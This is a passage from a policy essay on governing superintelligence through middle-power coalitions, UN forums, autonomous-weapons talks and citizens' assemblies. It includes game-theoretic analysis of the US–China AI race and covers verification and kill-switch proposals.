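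| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until adequate safeguards exist |

If scientists disagreed about a system, regulators would follow the most cautious reasonable estimate. A council would set the thresholds and decide on sanctions, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

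Cass-Beggs and colleagues test the scheme against two hypothetical futures. In one, AI advances slowly and safety research succeeds, so the joint laboratory has little to do. In the other, AI advances rapidly and nobody knows how to control it. The regime must keep computing power from anyone outside it, and even the joint laboratory refrains from training the most powerful models it could. CIGI's later report on national security scenarios takes a similar approach, and Cass-Beggs based the argument for a coalition on it.

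A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, though the paper says it must eventually apply to everyone. Middle powers could set up the conference, the scientific commission and a common licensing system by themselves, but they could not make the stricter rules work. For example, a joint laboratory with a monopoly on dangerous training is pointless if American companies can do the same training at home.

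Framework conventions can also be slow. The UN climate convention, which the paper gives as an example, opened for signature in 1992, and its first protocol with binding targets took effect in 2005. If the shorter estimates of when superintelligence will arrive are right, middle powers would have to negotiate the convention and the safety protocol together. Those most concerned about AGI's military effects would also want to negotiate the military protocol earlier.

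### Could they move a frontier developer?

Advocates credit middle powers with several kinds of leverage, but only one, control over chipmaking equipment, could force a frontier developer to stop. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools and materials. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti proposes using the West's control over chips and computing power to verify such a ban.

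An embargo would work slowly, because developers would keep the chips they already had. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage too. The campaign for a coalition is most visible in Canada and Britain, which do not make this equipment, so a serious first meeting would need the Netherlands and Japan.

Access to markets is the next best lever. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, told the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology in February 2026 that companies want to sell the same chatbot everywhere, so the United States might have to adopt safety tests if Europe and Canada insisted on them. Such a requirement could well change what a company sells. It would have much less effect on a model that the company used only for its own research or supplied to the Pentagon, and those uses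 matter most for an intelligence explosion or an arms race.

Energy and data-centre sites give middle powers limited leverage. Canada has plenty of hydroelectric power, but Tessari L'Allié told MPs that the country buys most of its computing power from American data centres. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the country lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence. A government cannot threaten to switch off computers in another country. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has argued for ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, but the government rejected an emergency switch. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that a switch would be effective only if countries agreed on when and how to use it. Building many more data centres would eventually give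 middle powers more leverage, but a developer that expected a shutdown would build elsewhere.

Middle powers also have talent. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both work in Canada, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Eminent researchers can embarrass a company and inform a government, but they can also emigrate. Britain has more direct influence over DeepMind, because British law governs what its staff do in Britain, although Google could move the most sensitive work to California.

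Intelligence ties, such as those of the Five Eyes, are useful mainly as a source of evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, found that the length of the cyber tasks they could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. Results like that might persuade a developer to delay a release, or persuade the US government to insist on a delay. Threatening to withhold intelligence would be foolish, since the smaller partners depend on American intelligence more than the United States depends on theirs.

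A middle power such as Britain can still draw on its diplomatic standing. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, cites Britain's part in the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation, chemical weapons and landmines. He also recalls that Britain set standards for in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes Robert Booth of The Guardian, who thinks Prime Minister Andy Burnham would like to be a go-between, as Harold Macmillan was for Kennedy and Khrushchev. A go-between can bring governments together, but this would affect AI developers only if those governments then passed laws.

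### What Canada has done

Canada has so far produced more discussion than policy. The Ottawa meeting in June 2026 considered the second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts wrote under Bengio's direction. Bengio told the participants that Canada could benefit from AI only if the technology was safe. One adviser complained that little had come of Carney's January speech at Davos, which called on middle powers to work together. The adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney demanded a pause in AI development now, so Canada needed a coalition. BetaKit says Carney reportedly agreed that same week that the United States could lead a coalition.

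Tessari L'Allié told the Commons committee that, besides leading global talks, Canada should make AI a cabinet-level priority, prepare for cyberattacks and job losses, and hold public hearings across the country. One MP, Mr Barrett, replied that Canada might first have to deal with harms it already faced, such as deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide. Another MP, Mr Thériault, asked whether defending against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy. Tessari L'Allié said that it was in the long run, and that only an international agreement could stop anyone from building systems that nobody could control.

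Hinton told the senators that Canada had fallen behind because it could not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and that it should work with other medium-sized countries.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes a more specific demand, calling on Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban on superintelligence. Its 13 named supporters are MPs and senators, including Liberals and Conservatives, and one signed on behalf of all Bloc Québécois MPs. The government has not adopted this proposal.

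### Britain's superintelligence bill

The campaign has gone furthest in Britain. Lord Hunt opened a debate in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026 by asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium, as Hansard (2026) records. By July, more than 125 lawmakers supported ControlAI's call to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

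On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it with a parliamentary lawyer. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They wanted Burnham to build a "coalition of the willing" and pursue a treaty through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

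ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security by neutralising or getting round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Waiting to see whether a finished system met that test would be unsafe, so the draft also restricts what might lead to one. It would require the largest suppliers of AI computing power to record their customers. It would also criminalise work on automating AI research, and deliberately improving an AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or design weapons by itself. The maximum penalty would be life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

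These prohibitions would bind the Crown so, if read literally, they would stop Britain's armed forces from developing an AI agent that could break into an enemy's networks on its own, even if every rival had one. Miotti says a ban should exempt AI for defence, but the draft contains no such exemption.

The draft would also create something close to a forum. Ministers would have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting on superintelligence every six months, consult the other Five Eyes governments, and prepare and rehearse emergency plans involving the armed forces. A government could do all of this without banning anything, so these duties are the most useful part of the draft for a middle-power coalition.

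The bill has little chance of becoming law. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech proposing a new law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The Commons scheduled the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November, but there is no sign that the bill advanced that day. Sobel argues that it will still force the government to take the threat seriously.

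*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that on the day the bill was introduced, the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Narayan later said a bill was unnecessary because copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer Breese quotes, called this an overstatement. Developers that train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners, but the law does not forbid them to train models.

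Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked ministers what talks they were holding with other governments on regulating superintelligence. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains the reply of 28 September, which describes the AI Security Institute's work with its counterparts and a British-chaired international network on measuring AI. The reply doesn't mention treaty negotiations.

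Burnham became more ambitious at the end of November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI had enabled. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he calls for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries. Under the compact, humans would have to be able to tell when an AI system was going wrong and step in. Developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would check their work, and AI would serve the public good. He also offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries.

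The G20 includes the United States and China, so this is not quite a plan for middle powers to meet first. It also does not include a ban. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Burnham hopes to conclude the compact at the summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. By then, if the AI Futures Project is right, AI may already be able to replace the best human AI researchers. A smaller group could meet much sooner and bring a draft to Manchester.

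### Objections and replies

Middle powers depend on the country they hope to influence. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's parliamentary campaign in Britain, told Ahmed that the UK relies completely on American and Chinese models. Tessari L'Allié warned that Canada's economy would suffer badly if the United States cut off its computing power. Most of these countries also rely on American military protection, so Washington could, without mentioning AI, penalize them for forming a coalition it opposed.

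Middle powers could reduce their dependence on foreign AI without advancing the frontier by investing in data centres for running and testing existing models. This would be safer than building their own frontier models, because if every member did that, the coalition would add competitors to the race it wanted to slow. The usual proposal, however, is for them to build more of their own technology. Berger wants serious investment in British AI, and Narayan argues that Britain can reduce the risks in the long term only "if you build this stuff here", according to LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*.

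The lack of expertise is a weaker objection. Hinton told the senators that the British government had set up one of the best AI safety research groups in the world for about £100 million. Smaller members could borrow the group's staff and methods. Access is harder to obtain than expertise, because Burnham can only ask foreign companies to be transparent.

The most serious danger is that an agreement would bind only countries that are not building superintelligence. If Narayan is right about Britain's data centres, a British ban would mostly forbid what nobody there could do. It might also deprive the armed forces of useful tools while leaving American and Chinese developers unrestricted. ControlAI's draft treaty terms include measures to induce other countries to join, and Miotti would add "credible deterrence". But Miotti's coalition includes the United States, and without American participation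 neither approach would put much pressure on a frontier developer.

A commentary in The Jakarta Post argues that the British debate is moving AI safety from technology policy into national security, where governments are more willing to impose restrictions despite the economic cost. A coalition of middle powers could encourage that shift before it had any power over developers, which is a better reason to start anyway.

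Middle powers could also avoid much of the danger by choosing which duties take effect first. Shared testing, incident reporting and joint emergency plans would help the members whether or not anyone else joined. Prohibitions that would weaken them militarily or economically could wait until the United States and China had signed.

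## The case for a forum open to every state

Both kinds of coalition would leave out most of the world's governments. Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, thinks this is a serious mistake. He replied to Amodei's June essay that month in an article for the Toda Peace Institute. He agrees that governments should be able to keep dangerous models off the market, but objects to the plan's international half, which treats membership for every country as a distant hope.

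Ryan argues that the dangers cross borders. A pathogen designed with the help of a frontier model will infect people whether or not their governments belong to the coalition. Inspectors have to go where the risk is, which may be outside the group of allies that trust one another. Governments are also unlikely to respect rules they had no part in writing. Ryan notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits the coalition might hand out. Yet many have overstretched hospitals, weak cyberdefences and economies that depend on a few digital platforms.

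The point about inspection supports a smaller forum than the one Ryan wants. The most advanced training takes place in the United States and China, so inspectors need access to those two countries far more than to the other 191 members of the UN. His point about consent is a better argument for including every state. A government that had no say in the rules could host a developer trying to avoid them, and more governments will be able to do so as training gets cheaper.

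Ryan proposes four steps:

- The UN General Assembly would open a process on verifying frontier AI before the next major leap in capability.
- The states most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting.
- Designers of verification would draw on decades of arms control to find methods that work between rivals with little trust.
- A body with broader legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary, with the UN working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors.

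The first three steps need only diplomats and experts. The last would require the United States and China to let outsiders restrict their companies' products, and Ryan doesn't explain what would persuade them. He does discuss the precedent of the Biological Weapons Convention, for which the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001 after a decade of work. He concludes that verification is hard to design, so governments should start early. But the same history suggests that a government can reject a design even after experts have spent years on it.

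### A special session on AGI

Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, wants the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. He chaired an expert panel on AGI for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents. The panel, which included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, concluded that national leaders urgently needed to understand the benefits and risks of AGI, as distinct from those of current AI. Despite its name, the Council is not an organ of the UN, and member states gave the panel no mandate.

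*Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, by Glenn, suggests four items for the session's agenda. An observatory would track AGI research and warn governments of dangers. A certification system would check that AGI was secure, honest and under control. A framework convention would set red lines and, like CIGI's draft, sort systems by risk. The session would also commission a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency, but Glenn thinks AGI would be much harder to manage because, unlike uranium, it could rewrite its own code.

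These ideas draw on a study for which the Millennium Project put 22 questions to 55 experts and thought leaders from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. Another 299 people from 47 countries then rated the resulting proposals. Specialists from rival powers can evidently discuss AGI with one another, although none had to commit a government to anything.

Glenn warns that armed forces are cutting corners in the same race as companies, and that swarms of autonomous weapons controlled by an AGI could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction. But none of his four agenda items is specifically about military use.

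The Club of Rome supports the special session in an open letter, reprinted in *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026). The Club also asks the Assembly president's office to send the panel's report to every member state and brief them on it. Glenn signed the letter, so this is partly the same campaign. The president could arrange a briefing quickly but could not call a special session alone. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council or a majority of members (97 governments) must request one, and the letter names no government that would sponsor the request.

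Some former heads of government want the UN to do more but do not ask for this session. Five members of The Elders, the group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, signed the group's declaration *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) with eleven others, including Bengio, Russell and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The signatories put peace and security first among three areas that need urgent action, and they say that armed forces are building commercial AI into weapons prematurely. They call for a more inclusive global dialogue in which the UN has an "essential role". The declaration does not mention AGI, so it is better evidence of support for a UN forum on military AI than for Glenn's proposal.

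### The UN's two AI bodies

The UN already has a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, which the General Assembly created without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Each year the Panel summarises existing research in a report that may inform policy but not prescribe it.

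The meeting, called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings together governments, companies, academics and campaigners for up to two days a year. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Neither body can make binding decisions.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), which carries the UN's announcement, says that every government had an equal seat and that organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. A week earlier, the Panel, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, had published a preliminary report warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the Dialogue's co-chairs, hoped the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", after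 the city where states signed the UN Charter, but it was not. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports appeals for cooperation and concrete action, but no commitments. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

The submissions suggest that it would be hard to keep a universal forum focused on AGI. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Many governments have good reason to care more about access to AI than about stopping a superintelligence, and they would shape the agenda in a forum where each has an equal seat.

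### Could either body discuss military AI?

The founding resolution's preamble says that the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue "are limited to the non-military domain". The exclusion seems to have been deliberate, because diplomats tightened it during the negotiations. The United Nations' June 2025 draft said only that the resolution itself focused on non-military AI. By the 17 July draft, the restriction also covered the two bodies' activities.

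The Panel's mandate does not exclude AGI as such. The Panel may set up working groups as it sees fit, so it would not need a new mandate to create the one on governing AGI that the Club of Rome has requested. It could study how people might lose control of an AI system, and perhaps how a chatbot might help a terrorist make a pathogen. But it could not study whether AGI would let one state disarm another, or how fear of a rival's progress might start a war.

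Military AI has its own series of resolutions. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace and security* (2024) affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage, from before design to decommissioning. It encourages states to discuss the subject with one another and asks the Secretary-General for a report. It explicitly excludes civilian AI.

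A follow-up resolution in December 2025 provided for a three-day informal exchange, after which the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, would write a factual summary. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchange, held in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, as the first such gathering under UN auspices. UN records show 167 votes for the resolution and five against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. In a separate text, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI.

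The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the country changed sides because it saw the new text as a step down the "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. Such a strong reaction to a three-day conversation suggests that Washington would resist a UN forum on AGI's military effects, even one limited to discussion.

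Neither set of meetings therefore covers AGI fully. A company that trains a general-purpose model to sell to everyone is working in the civilian domain, at least until an army adopts the model. The Panel can examine such a model but not its effect on the balance of power, while the military exchanges can cover an army's use of the model but not its training. This gap is the best reason for a special session, which could have a mandate covering both, though neither Glenn's article nor the Club of Rome letter mentions the gap. Alternatively, the Assembly could remove the exclusion of military matters when it reviews the Panel and the Dialogue at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Members that accepted the two bodies on that condition might then withdraw their support.

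### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These talks are the closest test of whether a broad UN forum can regulate military AI. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

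The convention's 2021 review conference agreed only to continue discussions, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021). In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The parties gave a group of government experts the more cautious task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This left open whether the instrument would be binding.

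Russia blocked the rules of procedure at the CCW's November 2024 annual meeting, and delegates spent much of a day on the problem before continuing informally, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024). The following year's meeting, which had a shortened format, lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*.

The experts made progress on a definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for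 Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the report significantly watered down, but said a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

Those states hoped to get negotiations at the review conference in Geneva that November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed them, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Russia again objected to the rules of procedure, which led to some formal meetings being cancelled. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'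 pact*.

Early on 21 November, the parties agreed that experts would spend two more years working on an instrument. The experts will recommend whether it should be binding, which the parties left open. The parties also have yet to settle which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

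Nakamitsu is right that the mandate is stronger than the last one, but a definition and a promise to draft a text are too little after 13 years. AGI would probably be harder because its civilian and military uses are difficult to separate.

However, around 100 countries agreed with one another and the resistance came largely from major military powers, so the number of countries taking part was not the main problem. The United States, one of those powers, would dominate any coalition of democracies. Amodei's forum would have to overcome the same American reluctance, with fewer governments pressing for limits.

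### Consensus, vetoes, speed and secrecy

Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons propose avoiding the consensus rule by negotiating outside the convention. In *2023 CCW falls short* (2023), Stop Killer Robots argued for work in the General Assembly or a free-standing treaty process, where no single state could block it. The Assembly has enough votes to proceed. Its 2025 resolution on these weapons passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's record, and in October 2026 its disarmament committee approved a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, note that discussion had already spread from Geneva to New York during 2025.

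States that are outvoted on a treaty can refuse to join it, as every nuclear-armed state has done with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons might still do some good without the great powers, by making the weapons disreputable and harder to sell. But a limit on AGI that left out the great powers would have the same weakness as a ban agreed only among middle powers. The Assembly's majority is more useful for steps that do not need the great powers' consent, such as commissioning studies, starting an observatory or calling a special session.

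If a country ignored the certifying body that Ryan proposes, only the Security Council could order every UN member to impose sanctions, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such an order. The Council does discuss the subject, however. On 24 November 2026 it held a high-level debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change, at which the ICRC's president argued for keeping the conduct of war under human control, according to ICRC (2026).

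Supporters of a UN forum can argue that American policy changed between the two votes on military AI and could change back. Even so, a UN body might remain only a place for discussion. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states keep the decisive role in international talks on AI, however many companies and campaigners attend, and that the talks produce "soft law", commitments that are not legally binding. He also observes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant talks. An equal seat at the UN helps only if a government can afford to send someone who understands the subject, and the Dialogue relies on voluntary donations to pay for travel from developing countries.

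The most damaging objection is that the process would be too slow, and Glenn supplies some of the evidence. He estimated in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, an earlier submission to the UN, that an AGI treaty and a system to enforce it might take ten, twenty or more years. In his later article, he reports that many experts expect AGI within five years. He replies that a long process is a reason to start at once, and that waiting for a clearer picture would allow AGI to spread before any rules existed.

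The reply is sound for the parts of his plan that do not need a treaty. The UN decided to create its scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel produced a preliminary report about 21 months later. An observatory might take about as long. The reply is less convincing for a binding convention. The autonomous weapons experts have until late 2028 just to finish a text. If the AI Futures Project is right, an AGI treaty that took as long would probably come too late.

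Secrecy also limits what a universal forum can do. No government will describe its best cyberweapons to 192 others, and a detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be dangerous to circulate. A small inspectorate could handle the secrets and report only whether a state had kept its promises, but the leading AI powers would have to let the inspectors in.

Some useful rules would require little secret information. Governments could agree, for example, on what to disclose when AI agents from one country break into computers in another. Any UN member could suffer such an attack, including states that no coalition would invite.

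## The case for a citizens' convention

Governments or their diplomats would fill most of the seats in the forums described so far. Advocates of a citizens' convention think governments are too involved in the race to judge it alone, and want people chosen by lot to help. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made this case in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, less than seven months after ChatGPT's release. In 2026 Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, applied it to the pace of frontier AI. They set out their plans in essays, and no government has adopted any of them.

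### Why choose people by lot?

A politician who slows AI down may lose an election to one who promises to beat China, and an executive who slows it down may lose investors. A convention member picked by lot faces neither risk. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the non-profit DemocracyNext, explains in Denizen's *Citizens' Assemblies* that members cannot stand for re-election, so they have no campaign to finance and lobbyists have less influence over them. They would still have loyalties, and an American member might want America to win as much as any senator does.

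A random sample would also include the people who bear the risk. DemNext's *AI Governance* argues that the dilemmas AI creates are political, so company owners, their staff, experts and politicians cannot settle them alone. Experts can estimate how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. But whether a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is worth taking for better medicine depends on what people value, and they have no more authority on that than anyone else.

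Landemore thinks experts often forget this. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore points out that the statement mentions society only as a beneficiary.

Parliaments also claim to speak for the public, so advocates have to explain why elections are not enough. Part of their answer is that people have lost faith in the institutions in charge. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly 8 in 10 Americans think it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but that few agree on how to do it or whom to trust with it. In one survey he cites, however, respondents trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry, so many people might prefer a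 panel of scientists to one of ordinary citizens.

There is also an argument for acting soon. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's warning that once AI can replace workers, the powerful will have less reason to invest in people, much as oil revenue lets some rulers neglect their citizens. If they are right, the public can bargain for a say more easily now than after AGI arrives.

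### What would count as public buy-in?

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban could be lifted only with broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and with "strong public buy-in", which the statement does not define.

Opinion polls are the cheapest way to measure public buy-in. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters all worded the question differently, which may explain some of the spread. The results suggest that buy-in is missing today, but a poll could not easily show that it existed, because respondents might say yes to superintelligence with little thought.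 *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) describes polls as only a broad indicator of how people might judge particular proposals.

An election gives everyone a vote, but on dozens of issues at once. A referendum isolates the question, but voters can answer only yes or no, and many will not have studied it. Members of a citizens' assembly do study it and can attach conditions, but they number a few hundred at most. Ireland held a citizens' assembly on abortion and then a referendum. That sequence seems the most convincing evidence of public buy-in a country could produce, because an informed group would propose the terms and everyone else could reject them.

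An American referendum would give only one country's consent. A superintelligence built in California would also endanger Canadians and Kenyans, and the vote would not commit them. Few countries are likely to hold referendums on the subject, so a global assembly might be the closest available substitute.

The condition also presupposes a ban. A ban already in force would remain in place if an assembly said no or could not decide. Without one, a company can keep training its models whatever the assembly concludes.

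### Two races and a stag hunt

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026), published eleven days after Amodei's call for a slowdown, makes a strategic argument as well as a moral one. It describes a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American companies and officials defend the race between companies by arguing that "if we slow down, China wins". If the race with China ended, the companies would lose that excuse.

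Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and leaves only for fear that somebody else will leave first.

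In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by continuing to race. The invented payoffs below illustrate how the outer race would work. The first number in each cell is the value to the United States, and the second is the value to China.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States paces** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
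| **United States races** | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If China paces, the United States does best by pacing too, because 10 is more than 6. If China races, the United States should race, because 3 is more than 0. The same is true for China, so both countries could settle into pacing or both could settle into racing. What decides it is how much each trusts the other. If the United States thinks China will pace with probability p, pacing is the better choice when

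10p > 6p + 3(1 − p)

which means p must exceed 3/7, or about 43 percent. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 6, p would have to exceed 75 percent. If it were worth 12, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust would make pacing the better choice.

The inner race requires more trust because it has more players. Suppose a company has five rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of pacing, and a single defector spoils the slowdown for everyone. The chance that all five pace is 33 percent, so with the same payoffs the company should race, even though it thinks each rival will probably pace.

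### Do the players want the stag?

The argument fits the companies fairly well. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September, said that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but he worried about the pressure to skip steps. He also described colleagues who shared his fears and had come to accept the race as a given. Like hunters in a stag hunt who settle for less, they seem to have given up on cooperation.

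Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, but their agreement is weaker evidence of their intentions than it appears. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed why promises may reveal little about intentions in a game like this one. In the table above, each side gains if the other paces, whether or not it intends to pace too. A company that planned to race would therefore also have reason to praise restraint.

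It is less clear that the two governments want a joint slowdown. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" suggests that he would value racing alone at more than 10. He may even prefer an open race to a joint slowdown because he expects America to win, in which case no reassurance about China would change his mind.

Beijing also rejected Amodei's proposal, but for a different reason. Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* (2026) that China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. Amodei had linked his slowdown to continued American restrictions on chips, so China may have been rejecting those terms rather than a slowdown itself. An offer that treated both countries alike would be a fairer test of whether China would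 accept one.

### Verification and a witness

Landemore and Tang argue that players in a stag hunt can cooperate without a world government to force them. Each player needs assurance that the others are doing their part, and ideally can see them doing it. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. She therefore proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not depend on trust.

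Verification would help even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the version where racing alone is worth 12 and keeping the agreement is worth 10, suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the rival to start racing again, which leaves both sides with 3. Cheating is then worth 12(1 − q) + 3q, which is less than 10 once q exceeds 2/9, or about 22 percent. But if sole control of AGI were worth 50, inspectors would have to catch about 85 percent of cheats. The value of sole control and the speed of detection therefore matter at least as much as which game the two governments are playing.

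Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has assessed AI risk for the US government, expects a deadly AI accident eventually to bring Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate. But he says in Shapira's interview *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm a Chinese halt does not exist today.

Embedded evaluators could do part of the verification, at least inside American companies. However, Landemore and Tang note that the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports would not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They therefore propose a witness whom all sides can believe, in the form of a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments.

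Such an assembly could not inspect a datacentre itself, so it would have to question the inspectors and decide whether to believe them, as a jury does with expert witnesses. This could be useful because a government would find it harder to suppress an awkward finding, or to invent a violation as an excuse for racing, if several hundred people from all over the world had heard the evidence.

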